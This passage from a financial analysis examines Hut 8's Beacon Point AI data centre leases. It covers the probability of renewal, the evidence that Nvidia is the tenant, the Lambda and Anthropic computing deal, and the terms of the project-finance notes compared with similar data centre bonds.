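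Newer chips could still make the space more useful to the tenant without more power. Hut 8 charges by the kilowatt, so if a future chip does twice as much computing with the same electricity, the tenant gets twice as much computing for its rent. That helps the case for renewal only if the old hall can house the new chips, and a newer building would offer the same benefit.

### How lenders and other landlords treat renewals

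Lenders mostly ignore optional years. Rating agencies give "little or no value" to renewals that depend on the tenant's discretion, according to Clifford Chance, and an extension counts only to the extent that the tenant commits to it at the outset. A borrower with a 15-year lease and options to extend can raise only as much debt as the 15 years support.

Oracle has leased all 974 MW of a larger campus in Michigan, and in May 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated the project's $14 billion of notes BBB. One reason it gave was the "absence of reliance on lease renewal for note amortization", meaning that the borrower can repay the notes in instalments even if Oracle leaves after its initial term. In KBRA's main forecast, the project's income averages only 1.14 times its debt payments, so a repayment plan that needed a renewal would be much riskier.

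Lenders can leave out option rent without expecting tenants to leave. A lender whose loan ends within the base term gains nothing from a renewal, so it has no reason to pay for one. Hut 8's shareholders own whatever is left after the debt, so the chance of renewal has real value for them. The lenders' practice is a reason to exclude option rent when judging whether Hut 8 can repay its debt, but it doesn't show how likely renewal is, so it can't provide a probability for the tables above.

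Rent figures from established landlords are a poor guide to the probability that the Beacon Point leases will be renewed. Digital Realty, one of the largest data center landlords, regularly reports how rents change when its customers renew. These figures can show whether rents are rising across a market, but they leave out customers who left, so they have to be read alongside the share of expiring leases that renewed. Digital Realty also reports leases above one megawatt separately from smaller ones, but each Beacon Point lease is for 352 megawatts.

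Many of the smaller customers rent part of a shared building in or near a city, where they can connect directly to networks and other companies. Moving would break those connections, which gives them a reason to renew that the tenant of a remote AI campus may not have. Their leases also tend to be much shorter than 15 years, which leaves less time for the building to age or for the rent to diverge from market rates.

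The same renewal rate carries more risk with one tenant than with many. A landlord with a thousand small tenants, each with an independent 80% chance of renewing, can count on keeping roughly 80% of them. Hut 8 has only one tenant at Beacon Point, so an 80% chance of renewal would leave a one-in-five chance of losing all the rent from a building. Having two leases spreads the risk very little, because the same company decides on both and would probably have similar reasons.

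Beacon Point's closest comparisons are other large AI leases, and these are too new for any to have completed a 15-year term. But a tenant can commit to more years early. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher Digital, which also came to AI from bitcoin mining, extended its lease at Barber Lake just as it was recording its first revenue from this kind of leasing. One extension during a shortage is weak evidence of what tenants will do in the 2040s. But if the Beacon Point tenant committed early to the first five-year option on both buildings at the assumed rent, the committed total would rise by $8.7 billion to $28.4 billion.

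## Who owes the rent, and how firmly

The safety of the $19.6 billion in base-term rent depends on the company that has promised to pay it. That company is very probably Nvidia, although neither Nvidia nor Hut 8 appears to have confirmed this publicly by early December 2026.

### The evidence for Nvidia

Two newspapers did the original reporting. The Financial Times named Nvidia in July, citing five sources, and the Wall Street Journal reported on 31 August that Nvidia held the lease. Most other accounts repeat one of these reports, so they add little evidence. For example, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* is a story from the news agency AFP, which had its own source for a computing contract linked to the campus but relied on the Journal for Nvidia's role as tenant.

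Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the first report of the lease. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company was working with partners on its DSX data centre design. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the report is true, since many companies refuse to discuss their contracts.

Hut 8 says the tenant is rated AA− or better, which narrows the list of possible tenants further, because only a handful of technology companies have ratings that high. Moody's and S&P both had Nvidia in their double-A range in 2025. The Next Web quotes Hut 8's filings as calling the tenant a "hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud companies, which would suggest Amazon or Microsoft. But Hut 8 uses the broader word "company" in its lease announcements.

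After the newspaper reports, the best evidence is Nvidia's quarterly filing of August 2026, which listed $20 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun and that Nvidia expected to pass on to other companies (Nvidia, 2026). The filing covers the quarter that ended on 26 July, six days after Hut 8 announced the second lease. It doesn't name a landlord for these leases, but their terms are very close to Beacon Point's.

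| | Beacon Point | Nvidia's leases for third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Total rent | $19.6bn | $20bn |
| Length | 15 years | about 15 years |
| Expected start | third quarter of 2027 and second quarter of 2028 | fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2029 |
| Rent in fiscal 2028 | $0.2bn | none shown |
| Rent in fiscal 2029 | $0.8bn | $1bn |
| Rent in fiscal 2030 | $1.1bn | $1bn |
| Rent in fiscal 2031 | $1.1bn | $1bn |
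| Rent after that | $16.4bn | $17bn |

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so the first Beacon Point lease should start in its fiscal 2028 and the second in its fiscal 2029. The yearly Beacon Point rents follow the schedule worked out earlier, with each lease starting at the end of its expected quarter. Nvidia rounds to the nearest billion. Its last figure is slightly high, perhaps because the halls will open in stages, which would delay some rent, or because the row has to add up to 20.

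A figure rounded to $20 billion can be anything from $19.5 billion to $20.5 billion. If the entry includes both Beacon Point leases, everything else in it totals less than $1 billion. Nvidia could have signed other leases with the same length, starting dates and total value, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

### Who signed, and whether the tenant can change

In July, Hut 8 (2026) described the tenant as "the high-investment-grade company that executed the phase 1 lease". Read literally, this means the highly rated company signed the lease itself. Nvidia also says in its filing that "we" have entered into the leases, but it defines "we" as Nvidia Corporation and its subsidiaries, so a subsidiary may have signed.

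A subsidiary with a full guarantee from Nvidia would be nearly as good a tenant for Hut 8 as Nvidia itself. Without a guarantee, the subsidiary could run out of money while Nvidia still had plenty. Hut 8 could hardly call an unguaranteed subsidiary AA-rated, and investors who lent $4.25 billion against the first lease would have wanted to know who was liable. If there is a guarantee, it should therefore cover all the rent for the whole base term.

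Nvidia lists the $20 billion as leases and reports its guarantees of other companies' leases separately. It therefore seems to be the tenant at Beacon Point, whereas Google only backstops another company's lease at River Bend. As the tenant, Nvidia would owe Hut 8 the rent directly, whether or not another company defaulted.

That could change, because Nvidia expects to "reassign" the leases. Reuters, summarising the Financial Times, wrote that Nvidia could sublease the site to neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In a sublease, Nvidia would remain Hut 8's tenant and collect rent from the company using the site, whereas in an assignment that company would take Nvidia's place under the original lease.

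Under American law, a tenant that assigns a lease normally still owes the rent if the new tenant fails to pay, unless the landlord has released the original tenant. Hut 8 would have little reason to release Nvidia for a weaker tenant, and its lenders would object. But the lease could already provide for a release, for instance once the new tenant has a good enough credit rating. Nvidia negotiated something similar in Ohio, where its guarantees of OpenAI's rent end if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Whether Beacon Point has such a clause is one of the most important unknowns in the deal.

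An assignment would probably also transfer the renewal options. Another company, instead of Nvidia, would then decide in the 2040s whether Hut 8 collected the other $30.6 billion.

### Whether the tenant can leave early

Besides being take-or-pay, the first lease has "no termination for convenience", according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Lands $9.8 Billion, 15-Year Lease*, so the tenant can't cancel just because it no longer wants the space. Particle.news is an automated digest and a poor authority for a contract term, but the claim is plausible because a right to cancel at will would make "take-or-pay" nearly meaningless. The second lease probably has the same restriction, since Hut 8 signed it on nearly the same terms.

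A lease that bars a tenant from leaving for convenience usually still lets it leave for cause. Large data centre leases commonly let the tenant cancel if the landlord delivers the building very late, or if power and cooling fail too often. They may also let the tenant cancel after a fire or other disaster if the landlord can't repair the damage in time. Hut 8 has not published a list of such rights for Beacon Point. Nvidia says in its filing that the leases' starting dates depend on when construction finishes, so the rent has no fixed due date yet.

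The rent is also less certain if the tenant breaks the lease. Texas law requires a landlord to try to find a new tenant when the current one abandons the property. If Texas law governs the leases, Hut 8 could claim the rent it lost but couldn't leave the hall empty and bill Nvidia for all 15 years.

A tenant's bankruptcy would cost Hut 8 much more. A bankrupt tenant can reject a lease, and US law then caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one year's rent or 15% of what remains, whichever is greater, though the 15% can't exceed three years' rent. Courts disagree about whether the 15% applies to the remaining lease term or the remaining rent. If the tenant failed on the first day of a Beacon Point lease, Hut 8's claim for future rent would be about $1.2 billion under the first method and $1.5 billion under the second, out of $9.8 billion. Hut 8 would also get the building back. If a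 subsidiary went bankrupt but its guarantor was still solvent, the cap would generally not protect the guarantor.

### Whether Nvidia can pay

At present Nvidia could easily pay the rent. It reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. The campus's first-year rent of about $1.06 billion equals a day and a half of that income, and the whole $19.6 billion is less than a third of the quarter's income.

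But the last base-term payment is due in 2043, and Nvidia has been making other long promises quickly. The August filing gives these:

| Commitment | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | $279bn | $119bn a quarter earlier |
| Computing from AI cloud companies | $36bn | typically six years |
| Data centre leases for third parties | $20bn | about 15 years |
| Promised equity investments | $25bn | subject to conditions |
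| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases | up to $3.5bn | payable if the tenant defaults |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's campus in Ohio | up to $105bn | signed in August; 20-year leases |

These amounts are not equally likely to fall due. Nvidia will probably use most of the supplies to make products it can sell, but it pays on the guarantees only if a tenant defaults. The Ohio guarantees also take effect in stages, as the landlord finishes nine data centres. The total had risen further by November, when Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which Beacon Point is less than 4%.

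Nvidia's long-term debt also rose, from $7.5 billion in January 2026 to $32.4 billion in July, although the company still held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities. The leases that had already begun carried $7.2 billion of future payments, and Beacon Point alone is worth more than two and a half times that. Leases that haven't started are easy to miss because they appear in the notes to Nvidia's accounts, not as debts on its balance sheet. The 2025 credit ratings predate most of these commitments, so they are a poor substitute for current ratings.

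### From Hut 8's hall to Anthropic's models

Nvidia doesn't seem to be leasing the space for its own use. Its filing separates the $20 billion from the leases Nvidia needs for engineering and testing, and a user has already emerged for roughly half of Beacon Point.

董's *英伟达当“红娘”，Anthropic与“AI云”Lamda达成350亿美元“算力协议* relays the Journal's account in Chinese. Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda, a neocloud, buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Hut 8's building. Anthropic, which develops Claude, buys computing from Lambda. Anthropic's contract with Lambda is worth $35 billion over six years and reportedly covers about 350 MW, close to the size of one lease.

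AFP confirmed the six-year contract through its own source. Reuters also used its own source to confirm the $35 billion figure, and placed the project at Hut 8's site in Nueces County, in a report that CNA published as *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). The contract between Anthropic and Lambda is therefore better supported than the details of what Lambda owes Nvidia. The Chinese account also has errors. It gives $20 billion as the cost of building the campus, but that is roughly the rent. It also places River Bend, Hut 8's Google-backed project, in the same region, but River Bend is in Louisiana.

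The $35 billion is not part of Hut 8's $50.2 billion, and Hut 8 has no direct claim on it. Anthropic would pay Lambda about $5.8 billion a year for working computers, while the rent on one building starts at $528 million. Over six years the rent comes to $3.4 billion:

$528 million × (1.03⁶ − 1) / 0.03 = $3.4 billion

That is about a tenth of what Anthropic would pay. If Lambda covers the rent in full, it still has $31.6 billion for chips, electricity, staff and interest.

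Chips will take a large share. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that each generation of Nvidia equipment at the Ohio campus could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. If that estimate is for the 4.25 gigawatts Nvidia has guaranteed there, the same spending per megawatt would come to $12 billion to $17 billion for a 352 MW building at Beacon Point. That would leave Lambda about $15 billion to $19 billion over the six years for everything else, including any profit.

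The larger difficulty comes after year six, when the lease on that building still has nine years and $6.4 billion of rent left, with annual rent rising from $630 million in year seven to $799 million in year 15. Anthropic may well renew, or Lambda may find another customer. But the chips will be six years old by then, and a new customer may want new ones, which somebody would have to buy.

No comparable customer is known for the other building. If Anthropic's contract covers six years of rent on one building, $16.2 billion of the $19.6 billion base-term rent, or 83%, has no reported end user. Nvidia has time to find one for the second building, which does not open until 2028.

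How much of this gap Nvidia bears depends on its contract with Lambda. According to 董, it isn't known how much Lambda will pay for the space or whether it must share its revenue with Nvidia. The accounts also don't make clear whether Lambda is taking the building for six years or fifteen. With a six-year sublease, Nvidia would have to find another occupier in the 2030s. If Lambda took over the full lease, it would be first in line to pay the remaining $6.4 billion. Nvidia would have to pay only if Lambda couldn't and Hut 8 hadn't released Nvidia from the lease. Lambda's ability to pay would depend on having customers.

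In the quarter to July, Nvidia began promising to buy computing from selected AI cloud companies if they couldn't sell it to others. The cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as outside customers take the capacity. In some cases Nvidia also receives a share of what those customers pay. It is not known whether Lambda has such an agreement for Beacon Point. If it does and Anthropic stops paying, Nvidia might have to buy the unused computing as well as pay for the building.

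The main attraction of the deal for Hut 8 is that its contract is with Nvidia rather than Lambda or Anthropic. Anthropic did not have an investment-grade rating when it signed, as 董 notes, and a 15-year lease to Lambda would have been much harder to borrow against. A default by Lambda or Anthropic gives Nvidia no general right to stop paying Hut 8 rent. But if Nvidia failed to pay, Hut 8 couldn't demand rent from Anthropic, which made no promise to pay it.

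Anthropic's finances have since improved. It went public in November 2026 with a base offering of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But by September it had also signed deals that year to buy at least $135 billion of computing, according to AFP, including a similar $45 billion contract with Nscale, a London cloud company.

Hut 8 depends on Anthropic more than its list of tenants suggests. The Google-backed project in the Chinese account is evidently River Bend, where the computing is also for Anthropic, on Google's own chips. River Bend and one Beacon Point building make up 597 of the 949 MW that Hut 8 had leased for AI by July. Google and Nvidia shield Hut 8 from this dependence during the base terms, but neither has promised to pay for the renewal years.

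### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing, because Nvidia supports the companies that buy its chips. Kitson (2026) notes in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* that Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and Lambda. Some of the money Nvidia put into Anthropic could therefore go to Lambda for computing, and from Lambda back to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia would record the chips as sales, although its own investment and lease had helped make those sales possible.

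By July 2026 Nvidia had $99 billion in equity investments, not all of them in customers. Gains on equity securities made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its $141.4 billion pre-tax income in the first half of the fiscal year. If AI companies lost value, Nvidia could lose money on its stakes in them while its chip sales fell and its guarantees came due. Peddie writes that Nvidia now has to convince investors that the demand created by these deals justifies the risk.

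Lenders seem to have noticed, as the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reportedly rose in July 2026. This means investors want more protection or charge more for it, not that they expect Nvidia to default. Nvidia may have had doubts too. It announced in July that it would back neoclouds with its credit in return for a share of their revenue, but by the end of August it had paused some of those deals, according to the Journal's report. The pause wouldn't cancel leases Nvidia had already signed, but it could make the second Beacon Point building harder to fill if the likely occupiers are neoclouds that need Nvidia's help.

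Nvidia defends the leases as a way to remove a bottleneck. It argues in its filing that AI cloud companies and model developers have plenty of demand but lack the credit to secure long-term access to buildings and power. Nvidia compares the leases to buying scarce components in advance, and it promises to limit them to exceptional sites where it can see customer demand. It expects the largest cloud companies to keep arranging their own buildings. It has also signed preliminary agreements with big investors who would put up more than $500 billion of outside money and judge the risks for themselves.

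Anthropic's contract gives that defence some support, because Anthropic is an AI developer with its own customers and has agreed to pay $35 billion for the computing. Nvidia's investment in Anthropic does not mean the demand isn't real. The arrangement would be much more circular if Nvidia were renting the hall, buying all the computing and counting the chips as sales.

The deal also looks good for Nvidia on simple arithmetic. At its overall gross margin of 75%, selling $12 billion to $17 billion of chips for one building would earn it about $9 billion to $12 billion in gross profit. That exceeds the $6.4 billion of rent after Anthropic's contract ends, so Nvidia could pay rent on an empty hall for nine years and still have gross profit left from the first set of chips.

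This holds only if Nvidia would not have made those sales anyway. Nvidia reported in its filing that it was short of some supplies in 2026. If other customers were waiting for the same chips, the lease may have changed who bought them without raising total sales by much, and Nvidia took on 15 years of rent for little extra revenue. If the main shortage was of buildings with power, the lease brought in sales that would otherwise have come later or gone to a rival. Nvidia describes both shortages in the filing, and the balance between them may have changed by 2027, when the first hall should open.

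Hut 8 collects the same rent in either case, as long as Nvidia can pay. Its main risk from the circular deals is that the companies involved could all get into trouble at the same time. Three direct customers supplied 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, and those customers depend on continued AI spending. A slump deep enough to threaten Nvidia's rent payments would probably also hurt Lambda and Anthropic, and Hut 8 would have to look for a new tenant when few companies wanted the space.

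## How an investment-grade tenant turns a lease into construction debt

The tenant owes no rent until Hut 8 hands over finished halls, which cost billions of dollars to build. In June 2026, less than five weeks after announcing the first lease, Hut 8 raised $4.25 billion for the first building by selling notes. It could borrow that much on an unbuilt data centre because investors were lending mainly against the tenant's promise to pay rent.

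### How project financing works

A bank that lends to an ordinary company can look to everything the company owns and earns. In project financing, the borrower is a company that owns a single project and repays the debt from that project's income. At Beacon Point it works like this:

1. Hut 8 put the first phase into a subsidiary, Beacon Point DC LLC, which is the landlord under the lease. The lease dates from 12 March 2026, and the two sides amended it on 29 April, a week before Hut 8 announced it.
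2. The subsidiary sold notes to investors and gave them first claim on most of what it owns, including its main bank accounts. Its direct parent, Beacon Point Holding LLC, pledged its ownership of the subsidiary as well.
3. The subsidiary spends most of the money on construction and keeps some back to pay interest until rent arrives.
4. Once the halls open, the tenant pays rent to the subsidiary, which pays its noteholders before it passes anything up to Hut 8.
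5. By the end of November 2042 the subsidiary has repaid everything, and Hut 8 owns the building free of debt.

The pledge of ownership lets noteholders take over the whole subsidiary after a default, with its lease and contracts in place. That right is worth far more to them than being able to sell a half-built hall in pieces.

The notes are non-recourse (Hut 8, 2026), so noteholders have no claim on Hut 8's bitcoin or its other sites. They therefore care less about Hut 8's finances than about whether the tenant can pay, what could excuse it from paying, and whether the builder will finish. The builder, Jacobs, has a multi-billion-dollar contract for the first phase, according to King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated it for Hut 8.

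Hut 8's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 9 June includes the indenture, the contract between the subsidiary and its noteholders. The indenture limits the subsidiary's ability to borrow more, pay dividends, sell assets, change the lease or run any unrelated business. These limits keep the rent available for debt payments.

Hut 8 itself matters most to noteholders during construction. If another company takes control of Hut 8 before the first part of the lease begins, and the notes' rating then falls, the subsidiary must offer to buy the notes back at 101% of face value. Once that part of the lease has begun, Hut 8 can change owners without triggering the offer, as long as Hut 8 or another qualified operator still runs the site.

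Clifford Chance describes a common pattern in which a bank or private lender pays for construction, and a bond repays that loan once the building is earning rent. At Beacon Point, the bond pays for construction directly, so its buyers bear the risk that Hut 8 never finishes the building.

The indenture also excludes from the noteholders' collateral the neighbouring land, any grid capacity not allotted to the first lease, and every substation and switchyard, even though the notes are paying for a substation. The electrical equipment is probably excluded because both phases will share it. The exclusions also leave Hut 8 free to borrow separately for the second phase.

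### The terms of the June 2026 notes

| | |
|---|---|
| Borrower | Beacon Point DC LLC |
| Amount | $4.25 billion, sold at face value |
| Interest | 6.129% a year, fixed |
| Margin over US Treasuries | 1.65 percentage points |
| Rating | Baa2 from Moody's |
| Interest payments | every 30 May and 30 November, from November 2026 |
| Repayments of principal | on the same dates, from 30 May 2030 |
| Final repayment | 30 November 2042 |
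| Claim on Hut 8 | none |

Baa2 is the second-lowest investment-grade rating and corresponds to BBB on the scale that S&P and Fitch use. Moody's rating therefore makes the notes investment grade, although Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8 on the sale, describes them as both "investment-grade" and "high yield", a term for debt below investment grade. The firm may have used "high yield" because the contract includes buyback offers at 101% and limits on dividends, which are typical of high-yield bonds.

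About 4.48 points of the 6.129% interest rate are roughly what the US government was paying to borrow for a similar period. Investors wanted the other 1.65 points for lending to this project. Of the $260 million in annual interest, about $190 million comes from the government rate and $70 million from the extra 1.65 points.

The indenture requires the subsidiary to set aside $481,892,625 for interest during construction. Using the 360-day year that is usual in bond markets, that is exactly 666 days of interest, enough to cover the period from the closing on 9 June 2026 to 15 April 2028. The construction period ends when the lease has begun for every part of the building, so Hut 8 was probably planning to have all six halls in service by mid-April 2028.

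The subsidiary must also reserve half of the next interest payment and half of the first repayment of principal. If the repayments follow the level schedule worked out below, the reserves initially total about $600 million. That leaves roughly $3.65 billion for construction, the substation and fees, or $10.4 million per megawatt of IT capacity. This is within Genoot's range of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt. If his range covers the same items, the notes would pay for the whole building at $9 million per megawatt but fall about $220 million short at $11 million.

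### Why the notes have a lower rating than the tenant

The notes' BBB rating is five notches below AA− (A+, A, A−, BBB+, BBB). The tenant whose rent will repay the notes is rated at least AA−, so the gap may be wider.

The tenant's credit rating reflects only its ability to pay what it owes, and at Beacon Point it owes nothing until Hut 8 delivers the halls. If Hut 8 ran out of money with the halls half built, the noteholders could lose billions even if the tenant were financially sound.

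Clifford Chance puts Beacon Point in a group of bonds that have an investment-grade company behind the lease but a lower rating for "structural" reasons, such as the risk that the building isn't completed or that the borrower can't refinance a large final payment. Beacon Point has no large final payment, so construction is probably the main reason for its lower rating. This explanation relies on a law firm's reading of the market, not on Moody's own account. It would be more convincing if Moody's raised the rating after the halls opened, with no change in the tenant's credit.

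Part of the gap would remain even after the building was finished. Noteholders would still depend on Hut 8 to run the building well enough that the tenant had no grounds to cut its rent or leave. They also rely on one building and one lease, while the tenant's own bondholders can rely on its whole business. And if the tenant failed, the bankruptcy cap on future rent would shrink the noteholders' claim.

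In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's explains that it judged a similar borrower, the New York data centre owner WULF Compute, partly on how durable and predictable its contracted income was and how strong its contractual protections were. It rated the company Ba2, which is below investment grade and three notches below the Beacon Point notes. Long leases to AI tenants are therefore not enough for an investment-grade rating.

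If noteholders take over a building, they need the tenant to stay and keep paying rent, so landlords, tenants and lenders often sign a separate agreement to that effect. According to Clifford Chance, Moody's method includes a specific rating penalty for deals without one.

The noteholders also have to consider who the tenant will be in ten years, since Nvidia expects to pass its leases on. The indenture provides for a possible novation of the lease, which would substitute a new tenant and normally release the old one. It also defines a "Creditworthy Transferee" as a company with at least $25 billion of tangible net worth and a rating, its own or a guarantor's, of about AA− from S&P or Fitch or Aa2 from Moody's. This suggests that Nvidia could get out of the lease only by finding a replacement about as financially strong as itself. Lambda would not qualify without a strong guarantor.

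### How much of the rent the debt takes

The indenture sets the amount of each repayment, and Hut 8's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 4 June came with illustrative project finances for investors. The calculation here is a separate illustration, not Hut 8's schedule. It assumes the subsidiary pays the same total every six months from May 2030, with more of each payment going to principal as the interest shrinks.

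There are 26 payment dates from May 2030 to November 2042, and the half-yearly interest rate is 3.0645%. The standard formula for a level loan payment gives:

$4.25 billion × 0.030645 / (1 − 1.030645⁻²⁶) = $239.5 million

That is $479 million a year. The debt service coverage ratio is the income available for debt payments divided by the payments due in the same period. First-year rent of $528 million would give a ratio of 1.10, but repayments don't start until around the third year of the lease, and the rent will have risen by then.

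| | Rent | Debt payments | Coverage | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease year 1, interest only | $528m | $260m | 2.03 | $268m |
| Lease year 3, repayments begin | $560m | $479m | 1.17 | $81m |
| Lease year 8 | $649m | $479m | 1.36 | $170m |
| Lease year 15 | $799m | $479m | 1.67 | $320m |

The table assumes that rent on the whole building starts on the same day and ignores Hut 8's small property costs. On this schedule, coverage averages about 1.40 from year 3 to year 15. Coverage is lowest in the early repayment years. In year 3, the subsidiary could lose 14% of its rent and still make its payments.

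Lenders often let repayments grow with the rent instead, which gives them the same protection every year. If lease year 3 is the year to November 2030, the rent in years 3 to 15 would support $4.25 billion of debt at a constant coverage ratio of about 1.37. Annual payments would rise from $409 million to $583 million. Hut 8 would receive more in the early 2030s and less in the early 2040s than it would with level payments.

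If the coverage ratio falls below 1.1 after the lease begins, the indenture allows but does not require the subsidiary to repay enough of the notes at face value to bring the ratio back to about 1.1. Normally, it would have to compensate investors for repaying early. The subsidiary calculates the ratio from its own forecast of income. Because the rent and the debt payments are fixed, coverage should fall that low only if something has gone wrong, for example if Hut 8 delivered fewer megawatts than it had promised.

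The wait until May 2030 to start repaying principal also gives Hut 8 room for delay. If the halls opened a year late, the subsidiary would still owe about $260 million a year in interest after mid-April 2028, with little or no rent to pay it, but it would not have to start repaying principal right away.

The final debt payment is due near the end of the base term. If each part of the building had its own start date and 15-year term, base-term rent would end in stages between the third quarter of 2042 and about April 2043, and the last debt payment would fall in the middle of that period. In the worst case for noteholders, the 15 years would run from July 2027 for the whole building, and the subsidiary would owe a last $240 million five months after the rent stopped. It could still pay by holding back part of the final year's $320 million surplus. Noteholders can therefore be repaid in full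 without any renewal rent.

### River Bend, with Google behind the rent

Hut 8 had sold a bond this way for River Bend about six weeks earlier, on terms described in its *Form 8-K* (2026). The tenant there, Fluidstack, is a neocloud with no credit rating, so the bond relied on Google's backstop.

| | River Bend | Beacon Point, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
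| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Margin over Treasuries | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Implied Treasury yield | 4.34% | 4.48% |
| Rating | BBB− (S&P and Fitch) | Baa2 (Moody's) |
| Who owes the rent | Fluidstack, backed by Google | tenant rated AA− or better |
| First repayment | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| Final repayment | November 2042 | November 2042 |
| Debt per megawatt of IT capacity | $13.3 million | $12.1 million |
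| First-year rent ÷ level yearly payments | 1.12 | 1.10 |

For illustration, the last row assumes level payments on both bonds. River Bend's 30 half-yearly payments would total about $336 million a year, compared with first-year rent of about $376 million.

Beacon Point's margin over Treasury yields was 0.20 points narrower than River Bend's. Its interest rate was only 0.06 points lower because Treasury yields rose by about 0.14 points between the two sales. If yields had not moved, Beacon Point would have borrowed at about 5.99%. On $4.25 billion, the narrower margin saves $8.5 million in a full year before repayments begin.

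Hut 8 attributes the better rating and margin to its own disciplined execution. Clifford Chance points instead to the lease, because the highly rated company at Beacon Point is the tenant rather than a guarantor. Google's credit is at least as strong as the Beacon Point tenant's needs to be, so on this view investors gave better terms because the promise to pay was more direct, rather than because the company making it was stronger.

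The 0.20-point difference can't all be attributed to the lease, though. Clifford Chance notes that the timing and the protections against construction problems also differed. Beacon Point's first repayment is due after nearly four years, compared with two at River Bend. Investors had also already studied the River Bend bond when Beacon Point's was sold, and some bought both. The ratings are even harder to compare, because no agency rated both bonds.

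### Three more data centre borrowers

The $14 billion Michigan bond is a useful test because it has the equivalent rating, BBB, but a very different tenant. According to Clifford Chance, its rating tracks the credit of Oracle, which guarantees the rent, so Oracle is probably several notches weaker than the tenant at Beacon Point. KBRA also forecasts average coverage of 1.14, well below the 1.40 in the Beacon Point illustration.

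The lease and the construction support make up for some of this. In Michigan the rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle can't cancel if the building is late. Oracle handles all operations and maintenance, including structural maintenance, and KBRA did not expect the leases to set any service standards for the landlord. During construction, a company related to one of the developers provides a limited guarantee, and the budget includes about 12.4% for unforeseen costs. Investors in the Michigan project are therefore exposed mostly to Oracle. At Beacon Point the tenant's rent depends on when construction finishes, and noteholders have no claim on Hut 8.

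The comparison suggests that good lease terms can bring a bond's rating close to its tenant's, and that a very strong tenant isn't enough by itself. But KBRA and Moody's use different methods, so equal ratings don't prove that the two bonds are equally safe.

Interest rates can vary even among borrowers with AA− tenants. Fleet Data Centers borrowed $4.6 billion at 6.500% for a 200 MW data centre in Nevada. Its AA− tenant has a triple-net lease of 197 months, or more than 16 years, but Fleet still pays 0.37 percentage points more than Beacon Point.

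Part of that could reflect Treasury yields on the day of the sale, but Fleet also borrowed far more for its size. It owes $23 million per megawatt of IT capacity, nearly twice as much as Beacon Point. At Beacon Point's rent of $125 per kilowatt per month, Fleet's 200 MW would bring in $300 million a year, barely more than its $299 million in annual interest. Fleet's tenant must be paying much higher rent, and investors are relying on it to keep doing so.

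Core Scientific, another company with roots in bitcoin mining, borrowed on much harsher terms. Core Scientific's *Indenture* (2026), dated the day Hut 8 announced the first Beacon Point lease, covers notes that mature in 2031 and pay 7.750%, a rate typical of debt below investment grade. Core Scientific initially repays 11.5% of the original amount each year. At that pace, it would still owe more than 40% at maturity and would have to refinance the balance or pay it in cash. Unlike Hut 8, it also had to pledge assets belonging to the parent company.

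The 1.62-point difference between Core Scientific's rate and Beacon Point's partly reflects tenant quality and partly the added risk of the final lump sum. It still gives a rough sense of what investment-grade borrowing is worth. If Beacon Point DC had to pay Core Scientific's 7.750%, the 26 level payments would come to about $525 million a year, almost all of the first year's rent. To keep first-year rent at 1.10 times the payments, it could borrow only about $3.88 billion, and Hut 8 would have to find the other $370 million.

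The tenant's credit probably made the largest difference to how much Hut 8 could borrow, because it opened a market where investors accept narrow coverage over 16 years. It had no effect on the 4.48 percentage points of the interest rate that came from Treasury yields. The lease terms and the progress of construction help explain why the other 1.65 points were not even lower.

### Has Hut 8 removed refinancing risk?

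Hut 8 says the structure "eliminates refinancing risk at the project level". That is correct if the building opens and the tenant pays, because the notes are fully amortizing and leave the subsidiary no large final balance to refinance. Core Scientific will have such a balance to refinance in 2031, whatever the market conditions are then.

The fixed rate protects Hut 8 if interest rates rise, but the company gives up most of the benefit if they fall. To replace the notes with cheaper ones before May 2042, the subsidiary would normally have to pay a "make-whole" price that compensates investors for the interest they would lose.

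The claim would also fail if the lease ended early. The subsidiary might then have to offer to buy the notes back at face value. The indenture provides for a termination fee from the tenant that could help fund the buyback, but if the fee were smaller than the debt, Hut 8 would need a new tenant and perhaps a new loan at the same time. A serious construction delay could also force the subsidiary to raise money on bad terms.

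### Who puts in equity and who pays for overruns

Hut 8 also calls the financing "non-dilutive", meaning that it expects to fund the project without shrinking existing shareholders' stakes by issuing new shares. The Energy Mag likewise saw the lease as valuable because it lets Hut 8 avoid relying only on corporate debt or new equity.

At River Bend, the debt equalled 95% of the project's cost, according to Milbank. That implies a total cost of about $3.42 billion, with about $170 million from Hut 8. Some of the borrowed money repaid Hut 8 for part of what it had already invested.

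In its closing announcement for Beacon Point, Hut 8 gives no such percentage but describes the project as "fully funded". The River Bend notes were to pay for "a portion" of construction, a phrase missing from the Beacon Point filing, so Hut 8's share may be even smaller than at River Bend. At the same 95%, Beacon Point's first phase would cost $4.47 billion, and Hut 8 would provide about $220 million of that.

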